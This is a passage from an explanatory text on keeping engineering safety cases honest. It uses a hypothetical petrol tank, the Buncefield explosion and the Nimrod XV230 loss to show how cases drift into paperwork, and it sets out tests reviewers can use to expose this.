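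| Main pressure | The company controls their career | The company may not hire them again | Heavy workload, and sometimes political or industry pressure |
| Power to stop | Whatever the company grants | Can refuse to endorse the case | Can forbid operation where the law allows |

An internal assessor can start while the design is still on paper, when changing a sensor costs little. A third party is more likely to question habits that everyone at the terminal takes for granted, but its contract should guarantee it access to the records and payment whatever it concludes. The regulator has the strongest powers, but they are of little use if its inspections are as superficial as those on Piper Alpha. For a tank that could kill several people, it makes sense to use all three.

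Three reviews can still have a common cause of failure. If the consultant relies on the internal assessor's summary, and the regulator relies on the consultant's signature, only one person has looked at the evidence. At least two of them should read the job sheets themselves.

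## Keeping the case true while the system operates

The reviewers judged the tank as it stood before the first fill. After that, equipment wears, experienced staff leave and managers find new uses for the tank. Any of these can make a claim false while the text of the safety case stays the same.

### From claims to rules on the plant

An operator in the middle of a fill won't consult an argument about failure probabilities. The company has to turn each claim into things that people on the plant can do or check. Some of these are operating limits, the limits or conditions that operators must keep to for the safety case to hold. Others are tests, maintenance, training and staffing. For part of the tank's argument, they might be:

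| Claim | Operating limit | Tests and maintenance | Training and staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1: At most 0.2 fills a year run past the stop level | No more than 200 fills a year | Check the gauge against a manual measurement; log every late stop | One operator watches each fill and has no other task |
| 1.2: Each trip stops the flow in time | Flow no higher than in the test | Time the valve after every repair | Operators know how to confirm the flow with the pipeline company |
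| 1.3: Both trips rarely fail together | No fill starts unless both trips are in service | Test both trips monthly, without cleaning the floats first | Technicians know why they must not clean the floats |
| 2: Inspectors find corrosion before it causes a leak | No fill if an inspection is overdue | Measure the thickness of the floor and walls | Inspectors hold the right qualification |

Staff should be able to follow these links in both directions. A planner who wants to test the trips every three months should be able to see that the monthly test supports claim 1.3, and an engineer who revises claim 1.3 should be able to find the test. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* (2026) calls this link a "golden thread" and tells inspectors to scrutinise any limit that managers have introduced without support from the safety case.

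ONR wants limits that operators can measure and understand. Its example is a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Whether the plutonium could start a chain reaction depends on its mass, its arrangement and what surrounds it, but the limit is a number of canisters because workers can easily count them. Suppose analysis shows that four canisters are safe but can't show that five are. ONR would set the everyday limit at one, require safety measures that prevent more than two, and treat four as the ultimate limit. Bringing in one canister too many would then still be well short of danger. Limits on continuous quantities such as petrol level also need a margin for instrument error, because the true level can be over the limit while the reading is still within it.

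The company must also decide in advance what to do when it can't meet a limit. ONR describes a power station that normally needs four emergency feed pumps, but whose rules might allow three for perhaps 24 hours, and two for a shorter time, before operators have to shut the reactor down. If one of the tank's trips is out of service and the other fails 1 time in 100, the rate of fatal explosions is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year, or 20 times the target. One day in this state uses about 5% of the risk that the target allows for a year, and three months uses five years' worth. The company might therefore allow a day for repairs, but it should decide this before a trip fails, when no delivery is waiting. ONR's inspectors also look for "temporary" rules that have been in force for a long time.

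### When the plant changes

Change control is the procedure for checking a proposed change against the safety case before making the change. ONR expects it to cover the practical consequences as well as the documents. If a new valve needs a different test, someone has to write the test, train the technicians and confirm that they carry it out. ONR's *LC 14*, a 2026 guide to inspecting how companies produce their cases, adds that the effect on other safety cases should be visible. At the terminal, those would include the pipeline company's case.

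Small changes are harder to control than large ones, because each can look harmless. Suppose the tank's trips fail independently, so that it starts at 0.000002 fatal explosions a year, a fifth of the target. Over several years the company makes three changes:

| Change | Effect on the risk | Fatal explosions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 240 fills a year instead of 200 | × 1.2 | 0.0000024 |
| Trip tests every month and a half instead of monthly | × 2.25 | 0.0000045 |
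| A lorry park near the tank, which doubles the chance that an overflow kills someone | × 2 | 0.0000040 |
| All three together | × 5.4 | 0.0000108 |

The second change multiplies the risk by 2.25 because each trip is out of action for about 1.5 times as long, and both have to fail. An engineer who compares each change with the original case will approve all three, since each alone keeps the tank's risk below half its target, but together they push it over the target. To prevent this, the company has to assess each change against the plant as it now is and keep a running total of the risk.

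Ageing is even harder to catch, because nobody files a change request for it. The tank's floor may start to corrode faster than claim 2 assumes, or the maker of a trip may stop supplying parts. ONR has seen cases for old facilities that still describe the plant as originally built. Someone has to compare each inspection result with the assumption in the case, even when the result passes, and do the same with near misses. A fill that ran late but didn't spill is evidence about claim 1.1, and ONR expects companies to feed such events back into their cases.

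### Three failed tests

Suppose the terminal has now tested both trips every month for two and a half years. A trip failed in 3 of these 60 tests. Each time, the technician freed the trip, tested it again and put it back into service.

The case assumes that each trip fails 1 time in 100. If this were true, the chance of three or more failures in 60 tests would be:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ − 60 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁹ − 1,770 × 0.01² × 0.99⁵⁸ ≈ 0.02

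So either the terminal has had bad luck that would occur about 2% of the time, or the trips are worse than the case assumes. Their observed failure rate is 1 in 20. If the trips are in the same condition during real fills as they were in the tests, and they fail independently, the rate of fatal explosions is 0.2 × 0.05² × 0.1 = 0.00005 a year, which is five times the target. If a tenth of each trip's failures share a cause with the other's, the rate is about 0.00014 a year, or 14 times the target.

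Three failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Independent trips would meet the target if each failed no more than about 1 time in 45, and trips at that limit would still fail three or more of 60 tests about 15% of the time. The results therefore don't prove that the tank misses its target, but the company has to show that the tank meets it, and its evidence is no longer enough to do that.

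If the case is live, the company reopens claim 1.3 and looks for the cause. Meanwhile it stops filling the tank or restricts its use. At the observed failure rate, the tank could be filled 40 times a year and still meet its target if the trips are independent, but only about 14 times if a tenth of their failures share a cause. If the engineers find that the same deposit jammed both floats, they have a fault to fix and a reason to raise their estimate of shared failures. The old tests no longer count after the repair, so the engineers can't simply go back to the figure of 1 in 100.

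If the safety case has become what Tim Kelly calls "shelf-ware", the technician writes "passed on retest", the planner files the job sheet, and the annual report states that staff corrected every fault. Everyone involved may have done their job correctly, but nobody has compared the three failures with the figure in the safety case.

The company can make this less likely by deciding beforehand how many failures will reopen the claim. If it waits for three failures in 60 tests, it will rarely investigate a good trip, but it will have about a 42% chance of missing one that fails 1 time in 20. Acting on two failures reduces that chance to about 19%, but brings a 12% chance of investigating a trip that is as good as the case assumes. An explosion would do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation, so two is probably the better trigger.

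### The periodic safety review

Checks on individual changes and test results can miss slow trends and rarely prompt anyone to question the original design. So nuclear operators also carry out a periodic safety review, a scheduled reassessment of the whole safety case. ONR expects one at least every ten years unless the operator has a robust reason for a longer interval.

The review compares the plant with current standards, which may have changed since it was built. It also checks whether the documents still describe the plant, whether staff follow them, and whether the equipment will last until the next review. ONR's scope, taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency, also includes operating experience at similar plants around the world, emergency arrangements, and the organisation itself. A plant whose equipment is in perfect order could still fail on organisation, for example if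 everyone who understood its protection system has retired. ONR wants reviewers to be self-critical and look for improvements, not simply assert that existing procedures are safe.

An operator that finds a serious problem has to act at once, even if the review isn't finished. If it can't justify another ten years of operation, it needs an adequate case for a shorter period and a plan for shutting down. It can review different topics each year, but ONR still expects an overall judgement every ten years.

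Operators still need to read test results between ten-year reviews. If the terminal's operators left its three failures until the next review, the tank might run for another seven and a half years at five times the target.

### Buncefield

The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield depot had a gauge, alarms and an automatic shut-off. The depot also had a safety report, which British law requires from the most hazardous chemical and fuel sites. The depot's legal operator was Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron, but Total managed the site day to day. The fullest official account of what went wrong is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), which HSE and the Environment Agency published jointly after the criminal trials.

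Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03.05 the next morning the level gauge stuck, and the control room screen showed a constant level while the tank went on filling. The gauge's three alarms all depended on its reading, so none could sound. Supervisors had come to rely on those alarms to tell them when to act. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it didn't work either. By 05.37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. Shortly before the explosion the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. At 06.01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

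The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days, and the Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the cost at more than £1 billion.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never established the cause. None of the 14 failures went into the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge was failing.

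The switch failed for a different reason. Technicians tested it by raising a lever, which set off the alarm without any petrol reaching the switch. A padlock was then supposed to hold the lever horizontal, because letting it drop any lower disabled the switch. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. The switch could therefore pass its test and stop working as soon as the technician let go of the lever.

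HOSL therefore nominally had two protections on the tank, but often neither worked. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other. Management never examined the two together. The previous switch on Tank 912 had also failed, and the site kept using the tank for about three months before replacing the switch in July 2004. A busy petrol tank nearby had run without a working switch for at least nine months.

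The safety report required a change-control exercise whenever the site replaced critical equipment. Nobody carried one out for the new switch, though it might have led someone to ask what the padlock was for. The report also stated that the site had critically reviewed its list of critical parts in the light of a risk assessment, but the list had no real basis. It said that the bunds, the walls built to contain spills around the tanks, met industry codes, but many of their joints were neither watertight nor fire-resistant, and staff had seen some leak. The terminal's fuel throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s, with much of the growth coming after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002, but nobody had assessed the risks of running the control room.

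A contractor wrote the safety report for HOSL, which had no employees. HOSL's board met twice a year and never scrutinised the report. The Competent Authority calls parts of it "aspirational". Independent auditors checked whether a management system existed, but not whether anyone used it.

Some of what went wrong was the whole industry's mistake rather than paper safety. The industry expected an overflow to end in a pool fire, so even a diligent operator would probably have underestimated the explosion. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the site's operators and regulators had considered a vapour cloud where road tankers load but judged it less dangerous off the site than a large pool fire. But HOSL's risk assessments left out a fire on several tanks at once, like the one that burned more than 20 tanks, even though the company knew such a fire was possible.

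The investigation led other sites to check their equipment. In February 2006 the regulators asked every operator of a major fuel depot to review its safety, according to the UK government's *The Buncefield Investigation* (2008). Once investigators understood the importance of the lever, the regulators warned sites that used similar switches. A company that could trace its safety claims to its equipment could look up which tanks had the switch and stop relying on it until someone had checked the lever.

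Courts convicted five companies, which paid almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The judge said the failings had less to do with cost-cutting than with "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety". The Competent Authority regulated the site, and its account concentrates on the companies, but it gives detailed evidence that the documents didn't match the plant. Total's head office had supplied a manual for controlling such risks, and the Competent Authority concluded that the explosion might well not have happened if the site had followed it.

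## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the fire

The safety report for the Buncefield depot described the site as better than it was. Nine months after the depot exploded, the Royal Air Force (RAF) lost an aircraft whose safety case had the same fault. This time an investigator traced the document's history from the contract to the final signatures.

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air while flying over Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, in support of troops. By Haddon-Cave's account, two warnings came on within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist near the tail. A crew member then reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw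 the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

Fuel had collected in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside one of the tanks, and a hot pipe had ignited it. The crew could not reach the bay in flight, and it had no automatic extinguisher. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so an RAF Board of Inquiry had to work this out from photographs and recovered recording equipment, which took seven months. Haddon-Cave then spent two years investigating the wider causes and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary.

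### How the fuel and the hot pipe came together

The pipe was the cross-feed duct, which carried air at about 400 degrees from one engine to help start another. Hawker Siddeley, the original manufacturer, fitted it in about 1969. It ran through the dry bay, close to couplings in the fuel pipes. If the duct had been hot only while engines were starting, a fuel leak would have had to coincide with an engine start to cause a fire.

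Around 1979 British Aerospace, Hawker Siddeley's successor, added a supplementary conditioning pack, an extra air-conditioning unit that drew its hot air through the same duct. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, the duct was then routinely hot throughout a flight. Around 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. If the No. 1 tank overfilled, a blow-off valve just ahead of the dry bay released the excess fuel outside the aircraft, where it could run back along the fuselage and get in again through joints and seals.

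Haddon-Cave thought such an overflow was the most likely source of the fuel. He ranked a leaking coupling in the bay second, and thought a burst hot-air duct that damaged the couplings was much less likely. If he was right about the overflow, XV230 may have had no fault that a mechanic could have repaired. The valve released fuel and the duct carried hot air, as designed. A study of how each component might fail would have missed this accident, but someone who stood under the aircraft and asked where the released fuel would go might have found the hazard.

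### From the contract to the sign-off

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005. New regulations made such cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, led by Group Captain George Baber, which was the part of the Ministry of Defence that looked after the fleet. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and the project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

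BAE Systems had therefore inherited responsibility for all three design changes it was supposed to assess. This was a reason both to hire it, since it knew the design, and to check its work closely. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the job without adequate supervision. Nobody involved the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the MR2 fleet was based. Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few of them even knew of the safety case.

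BAE Systems did list a fire hazard involving the duct, as entry H73, but it never assessed the hazard properly. *MASSC Issue 3* sets out the main errors about this part of the aircraft. The checks in the last column are suggestions, and none would have needed new research:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft | A check that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fires in the area | It had neither detection nor suppression | Ask a maintainer to point to the extinguisher |
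| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight | Ask anyone who flew the aircraft |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition | Open the bay and look |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Count the leaks in the maintenance records |
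| No mention of fuel from the blow-off valve reaching the bay | Crews had already seen the valve release fuel during refuelling, and such fuel could re-enter the fuselage | Read the reports of earlier refuelling incidents |

The safety case rated leaks "improbable" and cited in-service data for the rating, but the rating was far from the RAF's experience. At one leak per million flying hours, the RAF would have needed more than 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop to have 30 leaks a year. The rate may have applied to each coupling separately, but even if each aircraft had 100 couplings, the RAF would have needed 34 Nimrods in the air day and night. The leak rate alone doesn't give the chance of an accident, because a leak causes a fire only if the fuel reaches something hot, but with so many leaks the engineers should have checked what was hot nearby.

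The mistaken belief that the aircraft had a fire suppression system there probably did the most harm, because an analyst who thinks a fire would go out by itself has little reason to work out how one might start.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 had both labels. Many of these entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the job, and he concluded that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone.

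The project team or QinetiQ could have asked how many hazards were still open and whether any could destroy an aircraft. A printout of the hazard log would have answered both questions. But the project team had not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representative arrived poorly briefed and asked nothing useful. Haddon-Cave describes the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ gave its approval without reading any of the reports, in breach of the applicable regulations.

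The project team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". Baber later told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes. Army Technology reports that he called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe. Anyone rating H73 in 2004 could have seen this layout in the drawing.

In November 2004 the conditioning pack's hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". A project team using its safety case would have reopened every hazard involving the duct, much as the terminal should reopen claim 1.3 after three failed tests. The team finished the case four months after the burst, with H73 still rated "Tolerable".

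The finished safety case could be fully accessed from only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems' site at Chadderton. The company seems to have been pleased with it. In June 2007, nine months after the crash, a contributor to a pilots' forum quoted a notice that the safety case had recently won a bronze award in BAE Systems' innovation scheme (eal401, 2007).

### The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

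Haddon-Cave attributes much of the carelessness to a belief, shared by everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. The belief had some basis, since 30 years of service is evidence of safety and a new design would deserve more suspicion.

Thirty years without a fire like XV230's is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. If the fleet had such a fire once every ten years on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of going 30 years without one. At the usual 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates higher than one fire every ten years, which is already a rate nobody would accept.

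The aircraft had also changed. Flights before 1979 gave no evidence about the safety of the conditioning pack, which wasn't yet fitted, and flights before 1989 gave none about the permanent refuelling equipment. From the late 1990s the RAF flew the Nimrods harder, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, while the airframes aged. *MASSC Issue 3* also lists three earlier Nimrod losses. In one, electrical and mechanical failures led to a punctured fuel tank and a fire that the crew couldn't put out.

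The belief also explains how so many errors survived. People who think they already know the answer will treat a missing extinguisher or an improbable leak rate as a detail to fix later. The Nimrod's safety case was theatre in both senses set out at the start. Its conclusion did not depend on the evidence, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft could not have used the safety case, because they had never heard of it.

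### Would a careful safety case have prevented the crash?

Haddon-Cave states flatly that if the people who wrote the safety case had used proper skill and care, they would have identified the fire risks, the Ministry would have dealt with them, and XV230 would not have been lost. This is true only if a careful team would have found the danger and rated it correctly, the Ministry would have acted within about 18 months, and its action would have stopped this particular fire.

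The danger was easy to find. It was already in the log as H73, and an hour in the dry bay with a maintainer would have corrected most of the statements about it. The overflow was harder to foresee because the fuel started outside the bay and travelled along the aircraft's skin. Reports from earlier flights described it, but even a careful team could have missed their importance.

The claim holds despite the uncertainty about where XV230's fuel came from, provided the team had chosen to deal with the heat. If they had recognised the duct as the source of ignition, they could have kept it cold in flight, which would have protected the aircraft however the fuel got in. If they had worried only about leaking couplings, they might have replaced the seals, which would have done nothing about an overflow.

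The RAF kept the Nimrods flying after the crash, but it gave up some range and some cooling, and took on extra maintenance. According to AIN (2008), it suspended air-to-air refuelling of the aircraft and stopped using some of their hot-air systems. According to a post in the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod Airworthiness*, crews no longer used the conditioning pack, the cross-feed duct carried hot air only for engine starts on the ground, and mechanics inspected the fuel system every 30 days.

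The financial cost is harder to reconstruct, but a rough calculation shows what the Ministry could have justified spending to prevent the crash. At HSE's current value for preventing a death at work, 14 lives come to nearly £32 million. Even if an analyst had expected such a crash only once in 100 years, preventing it would have been worth about £320,000 a year, excluding the aircraft and any disproportion factor. The Ministry paid BAE Systems several hundred thousand pounds for the safety case.

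It is doubtful whether the Ministry would have acted. Giving up refuelling would have been harder before the 14 deaths than after them. In 2005 the RAF needed long patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan, and the project team was under orders to save money. The Ministry had also ignored an earlier warning. In 1998 a team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness reported too few staff, declining experience and the strain of keeping an old aircraft flying. The report was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting that September, which Haddon-Cave quotes in the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*.

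A specific finding would have been harder to dismiss than a complaint about overstretch. If H73 had stated that fuel could reach a 400-degree pipe in a bay with no extinguisher, and that the aircraft would be lost as a result, an officer would have had to sign "Tolerable" beneath that statement. BBC News, in *Nimrod downed by 'design flaw'*, reports Baber's evidence that with later knowledge the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly. He was speaking with hindsight and had a reputation to protect, but his evidence suggests that his team lacked information that a careful safety case would have supplied. Haddon-Cave's "would have" is too strong, but a careful case would probably have saved XV230. The main doubt is whether the Ministry would have been willing to restrict the aircraft.

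### Who was responsible

Haddon-Cave assigned "substantial responsibility" for the failed safety case to both BAE Systems and the project team, and a smaller share to QinetiQ. He criticised three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team and two people at QinetiQ. He found that BAE Systems had planned the work badly, rushed it and concealed the gaps, that the project team had "outsourced its thinking", and that QinetiQ's approach was "lax and compliant".

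Haddon-Cave also criticised two successive heads of the Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the Ministry above the project team. The organisation had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. He accepted that the pressure to cut costs, constant reorganisation and the demands of two wars went "some way to explaining" the failures of Baber and a colleague, but did not excuse them. Baber told him that he had at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors. The replacement aircraft was also late, which kept the old Nimrods in service. If it had arrived on time, XV230 would probably not have been flying in September 2006.

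On the day the Review came out, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again to the families. In a Ministry of Defence statement, he accepted that the ministry had "failed in our duty" in key areas. BAE Systems was less forthcoming, according to Haddon-Cave, who described it as a company in denial throughout his work. This was the view of an investigator who was by then accusing the company of deliberate concealment.

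The Review had no statutory powers. It sat in Ministry of Defence premises with some staff seconded from the Ministry, which could have made it lenient towards the Ministry. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the *London Review of Books*, thought its conclusions and its readiness to name people left no doubt about its independence. But naming people has a drawback, because those who expect an investigator to name them have more reason to guard what they say. Civil accident investigations don't assign blame in this way, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site.

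Unlike Haddon-Cave, the coroner did not think an overflow of fuel had caused the fire. He also recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave replied that the finding on the fuel went against the evidence and that the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP. With so little wreckage, the source of the fuel may never be settled. If the coroner was right, the safety case looks slightly worse, because a leaking coupling beside a hot duct was an easier danger to find than an overflow, and records of leaks were available.

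A more serious objection is that Haddon-Cave starts his account of the Ministry's decline too late, with the defence review of 1998. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned critique, argues that he had evidence of a 1987 policy, issued in January 1988, that ran down the system for keeping aircraft airworthy, but left it out. It adds that Baber should have inherited a continuous safety case from his predecessors. None existed, so he did more than they had by commissioning one at all. The critique is partisan and does not defend the quality of Baber's safety case. But if its dates are right, the Review put too much blame on the officers in post after 1998 and too little on those who left them without a safety case to maintain.

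## How a reviewer tells a genuine case from theatre

Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, but an inspector, or a manager who has just taken over the petrol terminal, may have a few days to review a safety case and no accident to work back from.

### The warning signs

British reviewers can draw on three lists. Haddon-Cave named twelve shortcomings of military safety cases. Tim Kelly described seven traps in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* summarises it at length. In its 2026 guide, ONR adds about three dozen symptoms from its own experience. The lists overlap heavily, so the table below merges their main points and sorts them by the two ways a case can be theatre. The letters H, K and O mark points from Haddon-Cave, Kelly and ONR.

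| Failure | Warning sign | List |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion doesn't depend on the evidence | The authors assume the system is safe and argue away bad news | H, O |
| | They make excuses for a design that nobody will change, or add the ALARP argument after the decisions | K, O |
| | They describe the plant as designed, without its wear or modifications | H, O |
| | They didn't involve operators and maintainers, or don't know the equipment | H, O |
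| | A neat claim covers a gap in the reasoning or the evidence | K, O |
| | They fill in a standard format | H, K |
| | Nobody with the skill to challenge the case does so, or auditors check only the process | H, K |
| Nothing depends on the case | The company's aim is to produce a document | H, K |
| | Staff can't get at the case, or never open it | H, K |
| | Users can't understand the case, or can't find what it requires of them | H, O |
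| | The company puts off problems it could readily fix | O |
| | Safety measures in the case are missing from the plant | O |
| Found in sound cases too | The case is very long, costs too much, has dazzling diagrams, or gives small hazards as much space as large ones | H, K, O |

One of Kelly's traps is the "apologetic" case, which arises when engineers write the case after the design is final and discover that something doesn't work. The company could redesign the system or restrict its use, but the engineers instead collect what evidence they can and argue that "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Another trap is the "prescriptive" case, in which the writers go through a standard clause by clause, or reuse the structure of a case that a regulator once accepted, and stop asking what is peculiar to this plant. Haddon-Cave reports that secretaries at consultancies had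 prepared some cases of this kind.

All three lists come from people's experience of bad cases, and none gives figures for how often sound cases show the same signs. A warning sign is useful only if it is more common in bad cases than in sound ones, so the lists are better for deciding where to look than for deciding whether a case is genuine.

### Seven tests

The procedure below begins with the documents, moves to the plant, and ends with the people who wrote and approved the case.

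1. Compare the date of the case with the latest modification. Get the list of changes to the tank and its trips, and check that someone assessed each change made since the case was written. If the company replaced a sensor in May and the case dates from March, its test results belong to a sensor that is no longer there. The dates can mislead, because someone may have updated the cover page and nothing else, and a new handrail doesn't make an old case wrong. The list also omits anything people changed without asking, so compare it with the maintenance department's purchase orders.

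2. Count the problems the company has deferred. For each one, note the hazard, the owner, the due date, how often that date has moved, and what protects people in the meantime. This shows whether the company acts on what it finds. ONR's model programme for a periodic safety review at a high-hazard nuclear site gives a rough yardstick: about a year from submission to complete necessary improvements, and about three years to finish all outstanding work. The total alone means little. Thirty overdue repairs to handrails matter less than one overdue repair to a trip, and a total of zero may mean that someone closed the entries by assertion. Still, a count would have shown that 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open.

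3. Trace the worst hazard from the top claim to the physical equipment. For overfilling, go from claim 1 to claim 1.3, from there to the test report and the technician's job sheet, and then walk to the trip with the job sheet in hand. The serial number should match, the sensor should be at the height shown on the drawing, and the valve should close while you watch. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which the 2026 guide replaced, asked inspectors to check that a company had recorded its requirements in a way that let people track them onto the plant. On a Nimrod, this walk would have ended at an extinguisher that didn't exist. But the worst hazard is also the one a company is most likely to have prepared for visitors, so trace some others chosen at random. If one hazard in five has a broken trail, a single random trace has a 20% chance of finding one, five traces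 have a 67% chance, and ten have 89%. No number of traces will reveal a hazard that is missing from the log.

4. Ask an operator on shift to name the limits. At the terminal, these are the number of fills a year, the highest permitted flow, and the rule that no fill starts unless both trips are in service. Then ask when one of the limits last stopped or delayed a fill, and look for it in the shift log. The answers show whether the case affects daily work. The operator needn't have heard of the safety case, because a limit printed on the control panel can work just as well. Managers may have coached the day shift, which is a reason to come at night. An operator may also not know the highest permitted flow because a plate with a small hole in it, fixed inside the pipe, prevents anyone from exceeding it. That is safer than relying on memory.

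5. Ask what the case changed in the design. SCSC wants the case to include a record of design decisions and the reasons for them, so the authors should be able to give a dated example. They might show that the site office moved from 150 to 450 metres from the tank while it was still a drawing. Authors who can't name any change were probably describing a finished design. That isn't always a bad sign, since earlier engineers may already have made the worthwhile improvements to a standard design or an old plant. In that case, ask what the case changed in testing or operation. A company may also credit the case with changes it had already planned, so check the dates.

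6. Ask the authors what finding would have changed their conclusion. A good answer is specific, such as "if more than 4% of each trip's failures had a shared cause, the tank would have missed its target, and we would have bought a different second trip". "We would have looked into it" is a poor answer. The authors can work out a better one by varying each figure in turn, which engineers call sensitivity analysis. As Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, point out, an argument drawn as a tree doesn't show how one factor can undermine several branches. If one technician tested both trips and checked the gauge, for example, doubts about that person's work would affect claims 1.1 and 1.3 together. A quick-witted author can invent a threshold on the spot, so ask for a document that set it before the results came in. A plant with several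 strong layers of protection may also survive any single bad finding, which is a merit. The authors should then be able to say which combination of findings would be too much.

7. Find out who could have said no. Get a name, and ask when that person last delayed something and why. This shows whether refusal was a real possibility. The person also needs the skill to take an argument apart, which Kelly thought people often overlooked when they set up safety case regimes. Someone who has never refused a case may be a rubber stamp, or may have persuaded the authors to fix the problems in draft. The marked-up drafts should show which.

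When one of these tests finds a fault in a record, the reviewer can check whether the company reopens the claims that relied on that record or only corrects the record.

### The same tank in two versions

Both half-pages below describe the petrol tank after its trips failed 3 of 60 monthly tests. The wording is invented, like the tank.

| Theatrical version | Genuine version | Difference |
|---|---|---|
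| The tank is safe for the storage of petroleum products. | At up to 14 fills a year, overfilling causes at most one fatal explosion in 100,000 years. The terminal can no longer support its old limit of 200 fills. | The genuine claim names a use and a limit, so evidence could contradict it. |
| Robust measures mitigate all identified hazards (see hazard log). | Overfilling (H-07) is the worst hazard, and its entry is open. | The reader learns which hazard matters most and that work on it isn't finished. |
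| Two independent, high-integrity trips protect the tank. | Two trips protect the tank. Both have the same type of float, and we assume that a tenth of each trip's failures share a cause. | "Independent" is an assumption presented as a fact. |
| The trips passed all scheduled tests. | The trips failed 3 of 60 tests. Each passed a retest after the technician freed it. The job sheets are attached. | The theatrical version counts the retests and leaves out the failures. |
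| The calculated risk is 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ a year. | If each trip fails 1 time in 20, the risk just meets the target at 14 fills a year. At 200 fills it would be about 14 times the target. | The theatrical figure still uses the old failure rate of 1 in 100. |
| Competent operators monitor all fills in accordance with procedures. | The shift supervisor keeps a count of fills and starts none unless both trips are in service. | A supervisor can follow the genuine instruction, and a reviewer can check it. |
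| The terminal will consider further enhancements in due course. | The maintenance manager will report what jammed the trips by 30 June. If there is no answer by then, filling stops. | The genuine action has an owner, a date and a consequence. |
| Approved: three signatures. | The independent reviewer wanted no fills until the cause is known. The safety director disagreed, and the director's reasons are attached. | Someone was able to object, and the reader can judge the objection. |

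The theatrical safety case looks better than the genuine one. In it, the tank has passed every test, beaten its target by a factor of five and been approved by three people. The genuine case reports failed tests, an unexplained fault, a 93% cut in the number of fills, and a disagreement between the reviewer and a director. Anyone who ranked terminals by the number of problems disclosed in their safety cases would put the one with the genuine case last.

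ONR expects a case to identify its own weaknesses, and lists playing down difficulties among the symptoms of a poor one. Haddon-Cave wanted authors to claim that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to state where the risks still need work. Systems normally go into use with limitations, so a reviewer should question a case that mentions none.

The genuine version may still be wrong. Trips that really fail 1 time in 10 would fail three or fewer of 60 tests about 14% of the time. The tank could then take only about five fills a year, so the reviewer who wanted none had a point. A reader can work this out because the half-page gives the number of tests and the assumed failure rate. The theatrical version doesn't give enough information to redo its calculation.

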